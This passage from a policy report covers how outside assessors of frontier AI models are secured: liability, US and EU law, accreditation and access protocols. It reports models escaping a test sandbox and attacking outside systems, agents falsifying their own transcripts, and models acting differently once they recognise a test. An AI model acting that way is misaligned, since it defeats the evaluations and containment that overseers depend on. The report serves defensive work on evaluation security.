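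**Staff screening.** A contract can list everyone who will have access and specify the checks they must pass. The SL5 draft starts with basic checks for less sensitive work and adds interviews with the candidate and referees for the most sensitive work. Checks are weak protection against someone like Charles Littlejohn, who rejoined a former employer in order to leak tax returns. The draft therefore also requires two people to authorise critical operations on the weights. A developer that does the screening itself could reject a critic and call it a security decision. An independent screening company that reports only whether each person passed would reduce this risk.

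The contract should specify where the assessor may keep transcripts, who may open them and when the assessor must delete them. Early deletion limits the damage from a breach but can destroy useful evidence. Anthropic found its fourth incident, from January 2026, only because it still had the transcripts months later. One compromise is to encrypt old transcripts and store them with a neutral third party while the assessor keeps the key, so that a thief would have to break into both organisations to read them.

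**Breach notice.** The assessor's deadline for telling the developer about a breach should run from the moment it suspects one, since confirming a breach can take weeks. UK AISI told OpenAI six days after its first alert on 28 July 2026. A 72-hour deadline would have required it to do so by 31 July. The developer should accept the same deadline for telling the assessor that someone may have seen the assessor's unpublished tests.

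**Liability.** A developer may want the assessor to pay for any loss it causes, but a small non-profit can't pay more than it has. If a theft would cost the developer *L*, the assessor's assets are *A* and the yearly chance of a theft is *p*, the assessor's expected bill is:

*p* × min(*L*, *A*)

RAND cites a reported training cost of nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $200 million, and the assessor has $5 million in assets. Security that cuts the yearly chance of theft from 2 to 1 per cent would be worth $2 million a year to the developer, but it would lower the assessor's expected payout by only $50,000 a year, because the assessor can't pay more than it has. Even unlimited liability would therefore give the assessor little financial reason to pay for the improvement, though the assessor would also want to protect its reputation.

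It makes more sense for the developer to pay. It could supply locked-down laptops or pay for a security engineer, as long as the money does not depend on the assessor's findings. Insurance could also help, because an insurer can pay larger claims and may require better security before offering cover.

### New conditions after the 2026 incidents

On 4 August 2026, after models had attacked real systems during tests at Irregular and UK AISI, OpenAI promised to review within weeks its approach to outside testing, including how it agrees on the scope of a test and what it expects on isolation, login credentials, monitoring, conditions for stopping and incident reporting. The prompt at UK AISI had listed the networks that the models could attack but had not explained what they were allowed to do on the open internet. UK AISI considers this omission a possible cause of the incident.

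Three days later, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model. Its definition of that level includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, but offered outside testers only "recommended security controls" for higher-risk work. OpenAI may have made these controls binding in its contracts.

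Without a shared standard, each developer has to write its own conditions, as Anthropic did before it resumed outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that its report on outside assessments described current practice because no prescribed standards existed. It planned a further publication relating this practice to established standards for testing and accreditation. The AI Evaluator Forum's 2026 open letter mainly covers what developers owe assessors, such as access and freedom to publish, so it does not provide a shared security standard for assessors.

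Irregular's promised white paper on containment could become the basis for a technical standard, and OpenAI has said it will contribute. Irregular knows the subject well, since its chief executive co-authored RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five security levels. But the company overlooked an open internet connection for months, so a useful standard would require someone to test for internet access before each evaluation.

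### What the law says about assessors

Most of the relevant rules regulate developers. None of the three US state laws sets a minimum level of security for an assessor.

| Rules | Outside assessment | Assessor's security |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission may evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so | Authorities must protect the data they obtain and delete it when they no longer need it |
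| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign the Code usually need outside assessors for models that pose systemic risks | Assessors must have appropriate security procedures |
| California's SB 53 | Voluntary | No specific rule |
| New York's RAISE Act | Voluntary | No specific rule |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audit from 2028 | The developer may impose restrictions |

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request access to a general-purpose model through an API or other technical means, including its source code. The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. The Act's criteria for these experts cover expertise, independence and diligence, but not security. Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to respect trade secrets. The article's duties to secure and delete data apply to the authorities, so the Commission would need to pass them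 on to its experts by contract. Article 78 less clearly covers an assessor whom a developer hires on its own initiative.

Developers can sign the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. The chapter counts an external assessor as qualified only if it has suitable expertise, appropriate information security and an agreement to protect any confidential business information it needs to see. The Code does not define "appropriate" with a security level or a list of measures. If a developer searches early and still finds no qualified assessor, it may go ahead without one, so a strict reading of "appropriate" could lead to fewer external assessments.

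The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers must also report whether outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

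New York requires an identical framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Earlier drafts of the law included an outside audit, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version does not.

In all three states, the framework must describe how the developer stops internal or external parties from changing or transferring unreleased weights without permission. This gives the states an indirect way to regulate assessors. If a developer committed in its framework to send weights only to assessors at SL3, it would break the law by sending them to a less secure assessor. But the developer can leave out that commitment, and the clause on weights does not cover transcripts or know-how.

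The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* treats the theft of model weights as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Illinois uses the same definition. If a spy copied a model from an assessor and kept it secret, the developer would probably not have to report the theft under this part of either law. The New York law also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else is responsible for a disaster, and a developer could readily make that argument against an assessor that lost the weights.

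Under New York and Illinois law, giving a model to an assessor does not count as deploying it if the main purpose is evaluation. A developer can therefore share an unreleased model for testing without first publishing the transparency report that deployment requires.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 1 January 2028, developers of the largest models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have followed the law and their own frameworks. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, stresses that companies will have to show they meet their own standards, so a developer with a vague framework may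 find the audit easy to pass.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that the auditor receive everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read material on its premises, and may restrict note-taking, copying and removal. These powers resemble the rules of a source code review room. The developer doesn't have to use them, so it could email its security documents to the auditor without breaking this part of the law.

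The law requires the auditor to have relevant experience and access to people with technical expertise in AI safety, but not to show that it can keep information confidential. It also sets no deadline for the auditor to delete documents or report a breach. Penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones apply to developers. A developer whose auditor leaked a document would have to rely on its contract or on other laws, such as those on trade secrets.

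The audit report will be sensitive because it must assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer has to keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a model and for five years afterwards. The report must name everyone who took part in the audit, which would give a foreign intelligence service a list of people to approach. The developer has to publish the report but may redact details to protect its cybersecurity, and it should consider whether that purpose justifies removing the names.

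State officials can obtain the report too. Illinois exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so competitors can't obtain them that way, but hackers could still steal them from government computers.

### Accrediting assessors

A bill in New York would go further and have the state accredit assessors. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), which its sponsor introduced on 29 July, would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year. Until the end of 2028, developers could choose any verifier that has no financial stake in them. After that, they could choose only an accredited one. The state would have to write the accreditation rules by July 2028 and could later withdraw a verifier's accreditation.

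The bill makes accreditation depend on a verifier's expertise and how it handles conflicts of interest, and does not list security as a criterion. But the state would also have to write rules that protect developers' trade secrets and cybersecurity, and it could use those rules to set security requirements for verifiers.

Accreditation would avoid much repeated work. If five developers each inspect the same eight assessors, they carry out 40 inspections, while a single accreditor would need only eight. Developers would also find it harder to reject a critical assessor as insecure if an independent body had approved the assessor's security. An accreditor could also stop a careless assessor from working for any developer, whereas a developer can end only its own contract.

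The main objection to these security duties is their cost. Suppose an assessor needs to spend $1 million a year to qualify. That is 20 per cent of a non-profit's $5 million budget, but only 0.1 per cent of a consultancy's $1 billion. The consultancy would easily qualify, while the specialists who know most about dangerous models might have to give up assessment work. The Frontier Model Forum already found in 2025 that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments.

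Developers would then choose from a short list of assessors. Both the Illinois law and the New York bill forbid payment that depends on the results, but neither stops a developer from hiring a more lenient assessor the following year. A shortage could also strengthen the remaining assessors' position, because a developer that must have an audit needs at least one of them to be willing to work with it. The EU Code creates the opposite incentive, since a developer that finds no qualified assessor can proceed without one.

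Regulators can avoid much of this problem by matching the requirements to what the assessor will hold. An organisation that only queries public models needs to do little more than protect its access keys. One that wants to keep model weights on its own machines should have to pass a demanding inspection. Small assessors could also qualify to work in a shared secure facility, which would spare them the cost of building their own.

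Illinois and New York will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their AI laws. Legislators could extend these fees to pay for secure facilities and grants for assessors' security, so that no single developer decides which assessors can afford to qualify. They could also let the regulator assign an accredited assessor to each developer, which would remove the assessor's incentive to please the client.

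Accreditation would not catch every weakness. METR's key leaked from a researcher's personal server, which an inspector checking only the office systems would probably have missed. Inspectors should also test how quickly an assessor notices a problem. They could plant a fake key, use it from an unfamiliar computer and measure how long someone takes to raise the alarm.

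## Which handling protocol suits which evaluation

A developer needs to know which risks each kind of access creates before it can match its safeguards to an assessor's access. The most detailed guide so far is the Access–Risk Matrix, which Hurel and colleagues published in May 2026. It helps a developer decide what to guard against, but a handling protocol must also specify where the model runs and what may leave that environment.

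### The Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues developed the matrix through consultations with individual experts and three online workshops held between October and December 2025. The 39 people involved included AI engineers, assessors, and security and policy specialists, some from frontier developers. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google, which has an interest in how much access assessors come to expect, supported the project.

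The matrix covers seven categories of risk. Three are attacks on the model's value or integrity: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities from know-how, and manipulation, such as planting a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. The other four are jailbreaks, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the assessment should have ended. Hurel and colleagues also rate weaponisation, meaning real-world harm, as a possible outcome of these seven risks.

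| Kind of access | Rating for model theft | Risks with a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | Jailbreaks |
| Reading its internals | High | Theft, accidental exposure |
| Changing its internals | Medium | Manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponisation, persistent access |
| System settings | Not applicable | None |
| Training data | Not applicable | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure |
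| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Accidental exposure |
| Tools and test environment | Not applicable | Persistent access |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Stolen credentials, persistent access |

These ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call "merely indicative", and nobody has measured how often each kind of access leads to harm. A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, not that the attack is likely or would do more damage than another with the same rating. Reading a model's internals and seeing its evaluation results are both rated high for accidental exposure, but a leak of the weights would usually be far worse than a leak of test scores.

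The matrix also has gaps. It marks stolen credentials as not applicable to the test environment, even though that environment includes the login tokens that connect a model to other systems. Hurel and colleagues also focus on what people do and mostly set aside misbehaviour by the model itself. A developer relying on the matrix alone would have had little warning of what happened in July, two months after they published, when OpenAI's models escaped from one of the company's internal tests and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

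Hurel and colleagues match most of the risks with technical, procedural and contractual controls:

- Against theft, they recommend secure enclaves, environments that block exports, session logs, staff screening and a duty to destroy data.
- Against reconstruction, they suggest need-to-know approval, reviews of query patterns and a ban on collecting outputs for distillation.
- Against stolen or persistent access, they list hardware security keys, automatic expiry, searches for dormant accounts and a check of the assessor's security before it receives anything.

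One division of responsibility makes the developer responsible for every technical control and both sides responsible for every contractual one, but it leaves out the assessor's own machines. In March, a thief took METR's key from a researcher's personal server, which no developer could have secured.

The list has no entry for manipulation, the power to change a model's internals, although Hurel and colleagues consider it the riskiest kind of access. The list does recommend isolated fine-tuning as a control against jailbreaks. A developer could extend this by letting assessors alter only a disposable copy of the model, then using a hash to check that the version it releases is unchanged.

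### What carries over from medicine, tax and weapons inspections

Clinical trial platforms let researchers analyse patients' records without downloading them, and a similar arrangement has worked for AI training data. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a trial in which EleutherAI, an AI research group, played the developer and hosted a private dataset of more than 200,000 documents. The assessor wrote search code using mock data with the same structure as the real data but none of its contents. EleutherAI reviewed the code, ran it on the real documents, inspected the results and released a summary, so the assessor never read the documents.

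The assessor searched for documents on three fairly harmless biological agents as stand-ins for dangerous ones. For the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, 79 per cent of the flagged documents were relevant (precision), and the search flagged 79 per cent of the relevant documents (recall). For influenza, precision was 21 per cent and recall was 57 per cent.

A search like this can still show whether the data covers a subject at all. If it has an independent 57 per cent chance of finding each relevant document, it will miss all *k* of them with probability 0.43ᵏ, which is 43 per cent for one document and 1.5 per cent for five. In practice the chances are not independent, because the same search could miss all the documents that share an unusual spelling.

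The partners could calculate recall only because they already knew which documents were relevant. In a real audit the assessor would not know, so OpenMined advises assessors to measure how well a search performs before using it on hidden data. The assessor in the trial also could not confirm that EleutherAI had run the code on the promised dataset.

AI developers can also use the output checks that trial platforms use, but the checker has to look for files that could hold weights, or sets of results that reveal the model's design, rather than tables that identify a patient. In both cases the checker has to compare each new release with earlier ones. One list of output probabilities reveals very little about a model, but Carlini and colleagues recovered an entire layer from many such lists.

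Listing analysts by name, as the tax code does, suits AI assessments well because a developer can closely monitor a few separate accounts. Managed access, which comes from chemical weapons inspections, also suits AI assessments when the assessor has a specific question.

A developer can anonymise user conversations and incident reports before an assessor reads them, but anonymisation does not work for model weights. A clinical trial platform can delete a patient's name and keep the blood pressure readings that researchers need. A developer cannot remove the sensitive part of a model in the same way, because the weights an assessor needs are the same ones a thief wants. Quantisation rounds the weights but still leaves a working model.

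Penalties after a leak also help less here than they do for tax data. Charles Littlejohn's prison sentence did not retrieve the tax returns he stole, but the people he harmed could sue. If someone steals a model without safeguards from an assessor and uses it in a cyberattack, the victims may never learn where the attacker got it, and the assessor probably could not pay for the damage. Penalties are still worth having because they deter some insiders, but a developer should not accept weaker technical limits in exchange for a tougher contract.

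An AI agent may try to escape the secure workspace where it is being tested. None of the older systems, including those for patient records, has to deal with this risk. For tests of autonomous models, developers and assessors therefore need methods from computer security as well as the rules that protect confidential information.

### Protocols for seven kinds of evaluation

The table below gives the least access each assessor needs to answer their question, which may still be deep access. A dagger (†) marks a choice inferred from the evidence on leaks and safeguards. The other choices follow arrangements that developers and assessors have used, though some precedents are limited. A single trial supports the entry on training data, and the nearest precedent for a security audit is METR's work on Anthropic's monitoring.

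| Evaluation | Least access needed | Where the model runs | What may leave | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box capability test | Queries to the final checkpoint, with raw reasoning | On the developer's servers, or in an enclave if the questions are secret | Answers and scores; reasoning traces only if the assessor must reread them† | The model recognises the test and behaves differently |
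| Safeguards-off misuse test | Queries to a helpful-only version with its filters off | On the developer's servers, through a key with a query limit† | Scores and a few redacted examples† | A thief uses the assessor's login to get dangerous help |
| Autonomous cyber test | A model that can use tools, with filters off only if the question requires it† | On the developer's servers, with its tools in a sealed and tested network† | Scores and logs, after the run ends† | The model finds an unknown way out |
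| Fine-tuning test | Training on the assessor's examples, then queries | On the developer's servers, as a disposable copy† | Answers and scores, but not the altered weights | Leaked examples show others how to remove safeguards |
| White-box study | Activations, gradients and the power to alter internal signals† | In an enclave or secure room that the developer hosts† | Capped scores and checked excerpts† | A program hides secrets in permitted results |
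| Training-data audit | Approved searches of the data | No model needed; the data stays with the developer | Counts and checked summaries | The developer supplies an incomplete dataset |
| Audit of security practices | Documents, interviews and tests of live controls | On the developer's own live systems | Findings, with agreed redactions | The report helps an attacker |

In a black-box test, the assessor also needs to know that it is testing the same model throughout. Brundage and colleagues list cases in which companies switched to a compressed or weaker model under heavy load without telling the assessor, or invalidated earlier results by updating the model partway through. The developer should freeze one version for the test and attach its identifier to every answer.

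For a test with safeguards turned off, a query limit protects against the kind of theft METR suffered. If the assessor plans 10,000 queries, the developer can issue a key that stops working after 12,000. A thief then cannot keep using the model for weeks, and the assessor will notice when its own queries start to fail. The assessor should read most of the dangerous answers in a secure workspace, because each transcript it takes away could help an attacker even if the model stays secure.

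The autonomous cyber test needs the most caution. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face after escaping through a package-registry proxy, a server that fetches software components for machines with no other internet connection. According to CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models*, the flaw was previously unknown, so a check for known weaknesses would not have found it. An assessor can reduce the risk by copying the necessary software into the test network beforehand and removing the live connection. Someone should then try to reach an outside website from each machine before the model starts.

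The assessor also needs network logs that the model cannot alter. Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments describes what METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's records of the escape. The agents had learned to falsify the commands and results in their transcripts, which affected about 7 per cent of the transcripts reviewed. The investigators also estimated that about 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing because machines had reset or runs had ended early.

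A model altered in a fine-tuning test may answer any request, so the developer has to track and delete it like any other version without safeguards. The training examples and bypass strategies are also sensitive. Charnock and colleagues warn that a leak could help people misuse models. If the same examples work on an open model, a thief would not need access to the developer's. The assessor should therefore guard this material as carefully as its unpublished tests.

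For a training-data audit, the developer could record a hash of the dataset when training begins and give it to a third party. The assessor could then check that the data it searches matches the hash. This would not reveal data that the developer left out of the hash, so the assessor might also compare the dataset's size with records of how much data the training run processed.

Outsiders may be able to demand the documents a security audit produces. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Keeping an auditor's detailed notes in the developer's building protects them from theft at the auditor's office, but a court could still order the developer to hand them over. The auditor should write down only what the findings require, and contracts should oblige each side to warn the other of a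 legal demand where the law allows.

### A white-box study from request to closure

Suppose a developer has an unreleased model with a trillion parameters, and an assessor suspects that the model recognises safety tests without saying so. The assessor wants to see whether the model behaves worse when researchers suppress that recognition. The assessor plans 5,000 test runs of 2,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. The following procedure is a proposal, but most of its parts come from the enclave trials and the older inspection systems.

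On 1 February the assessor sends a short request for activations from 20 of the model's 100 layers. In it, the assessor explains why the model's written answers cannot settle the question and names three analysts. The developer has five working days to agree or to suggest another way of answering the same question. The developer appoints a custodian, who is responsible for the weights, and both sides choose a neutral checker, whom neither can dismiss alone, to review what leaves. Each side also names someone who will answer the phone at any hour.

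The analysts spend the next two weeks writing their program on an open model. The program includes a probe that reads activations and estimates how strongly the model recognises a test. The developer's engineers review the code for anything that could pack weights into the results, but do not see the assessor's prompts. Both sides then check the enclave's attestation and firmware, and record a hash of the weights. The work begins on 22 February and should take 20 working days, the same period as in the EU's Code of Practice.

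The limit on egress follows from the question. If each layer produces 10,000 two-byte values per token, the raw activations from 20 layers would come to 400 KB per token and 4 TB for the whole study, four times the size of a one-terabyte weight file. The analysts do not need them outside the enclave. Their program exports one score per token, rounded to one of 16 levels:

10,000,000 × log₂ 16 bits = 40,000,000 bits = 5 MB

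The two sides set a 10 MB limit for the study, which leaves room to repeat nearly all the runs. Even if a malicious program filled all 10 MB with stolen weights, it would extract only 1/100,000 of the model.

Software releases the scores automatically if they fit the agreed format. The assessor may also request up to 50 short excerpts from the model's answers. An excerpt could reveal the developer's secrets to the assessor or the assessor's questions to the developer, so the neutral checker reads it first and sends it only to the assessor.

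The enclave stops the session if any of these things happens:

- a file exceeds the limit or has the wrong format;
- someone outside the list of three analysts logs in;
- the enclave's software changes, or its manufacturer announces a flaw that affects it;
- the model tries to open a network connection.

Either side can also stop the session by hand, but both must agree to restart it. The checker records the reason, and the developer adds any lost time to the end. Otherwise, a developer that disliked the early results could use up the assessor's 20 days with false alarms.

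Suppose an analyst's script mistakenly requests the raw activations for one run on 10 March. The file is 800 MB, so the software blocks it and stops the session. The checker confirms that nothing left the enclave, the analyst corrects the script and work resumes the next morning. This counts as a stop but not a breach, and it moves the end of the study from Friday 19 March to Monday 22 March.

If the assessor suspected that an outsider had obtained an analyst's login, it would have to telephone the developer within an hour. Within 24 hours, it would have to send a written account listing everything the login could access. These deadlines are much shorter than the 72 hours that might suit an ordinary test, because the developer can shut out an intruder only while the intruder is still active. The developer would have to give the assessor the same notice if it suspected that someone had read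 the prompts.

On 22 March the custodian shuts down the enclave, which destroys the key to its memory, and the analysts' accounts expire. The developer deletes the encrypted prompts. The assessor keeps the scores and excerpts for a year after publication so it can defend its findings, then deletes them. In its report, the assessor gives the number of stops and the amount of data exported, and lists anything the developer refused to provide.

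The probe needs separate handling. The neutral checker can hold an encrypted copy and use it once more, to test the version the developer eventually releases. If the developer kept the probe, its engineers could train the model until the probe no longer gave a warning, and the model might only learn to hide the signal. A copy kept by the assessor could be stolen, and the thief could learn the model's width from the probe's length.

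### Whether minimal access gives false reassurance

Critics of minimal access have strong evidence that shallow tests miss bad behaviour. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research in collaboration with AVERI, reports an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. In the first comparison, someone who only watched the unedited model would have seen little more than half of the misbehaviour.

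Assessors who read a model's reasoning can still miss its awareness of being tested. When Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity, it found unspoken awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for awareness the model put into words. An assessor with only the text would have missed most of this awareness.

A clean result from a weak test can still be misleading even if everyone reports it honestly. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and a test never raises a false alarm but misses the tendency half the time. After a clean result, the chance that the model has the tendency is:

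(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5.3 per cent

If a deeper test missed the tendency only 10 per cent of the time, a clean result would lower the chance to about 1.1 per cent. A member of the public reading "no evidence of danger" in both reports could not tell which one came from the deeper test.

Apollo Research wants assessors to have, at a minimum, access to a model's raw reasoning and activations, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also wants them to have the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers. Apollo assesses models for a living, so it benefits from wider access, but its figures support giving assessors that access when they test for deception. The figures are less relevant to a simple test of whether a model can complete a programming task, where it usually has less reason to hide its ability.

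The evidence supports giving assessors deeper access but offers little reason to hand over the weights, since researchers can run all these experiments while the model stays on the developer's servers. Apollo itself expects that sensitive evaluations could take place in isolated environments.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might suit a minor update, grey-box access a model with significantly greater abilities, and white-box access a model whose release depends on the result. This is a sensible starting point, but a small update can also change how a model behaves when it detects no monitoring. An assessor that sees signs of this should be able to ask for deeper access without waiting for the next major model.

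Restrictions on custody can hinder exploratory analysis, because an analyst who must submit every program for review cannot easily follow an unexpected clue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that some trade-offs remain between scrutiny, security and efficiency. One way to reduce these trade-offs is to let analysts explore freely in a secure room at the developer's offices, where they can see activations on a screen but export nothing. They can then write a fixed program for the final test in an enclave.

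If the developer refuses access needed to answer the question, the assessor should report that the test was inconclusive. Hurel and colleagues recommend that security concerns should not prevent safety-critical evaluations, but a developer that can call any inconvenient request a security risk has little reason to look for a safe way to grant it.

### When a copy is justified

Keeping test questions secret is a weak reason to hand over a model. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside assessor received an unencrypted copy of frontier weights to protect a benchmark, and an enclave can now protect the questions considerably without handing over such a copy.

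The strongest case for giving assessors a copy of the model is a classified government test. A nuclear weapons laboratory might need to compare a model's answers with secret designs, and it could not safely put the questions or the grading on a company's servers. The government would already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, but the developer should still ask for evidence that they can protect the model.

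A copy of the weights may also be justified if an investigator has good reason to think that the developer is falsifying results. If the developer controls the machines, software and logs, more access to the same system may not show whether the results are false. The investigator should first try an enclave run by a neutral company, because it keeps the weights encrypted. A copy makes sense only if the investigator cannot trust the available hardware or needs to do something the enclave does not allow.

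Researchers sometimes need to repeat an old test after a developer has withdrawn the model. The developer could keep the model available to them, but it might refuse or go out of business. A neutral archive could hold an encrypted copy and release the key only for an approved study. This is easier to justify for an old model than for a new one because its theft would usually do less commercial damage, although an old model with its safeguards off could still be dangerous.

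Any recipient should be at least as secure as the developer, run the copy on machines with no outside connection, and keep it for as short a time as possible. If a recipient's chance of leaking a model is a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance over 30 days is about 0.08 per cent. A one-month loan is much safer than a permanent archive, provided the recipient deletes the file. An assessor that cannot meet these conditions should send its analysts to a secure government or neutral facility and leave the weights there.
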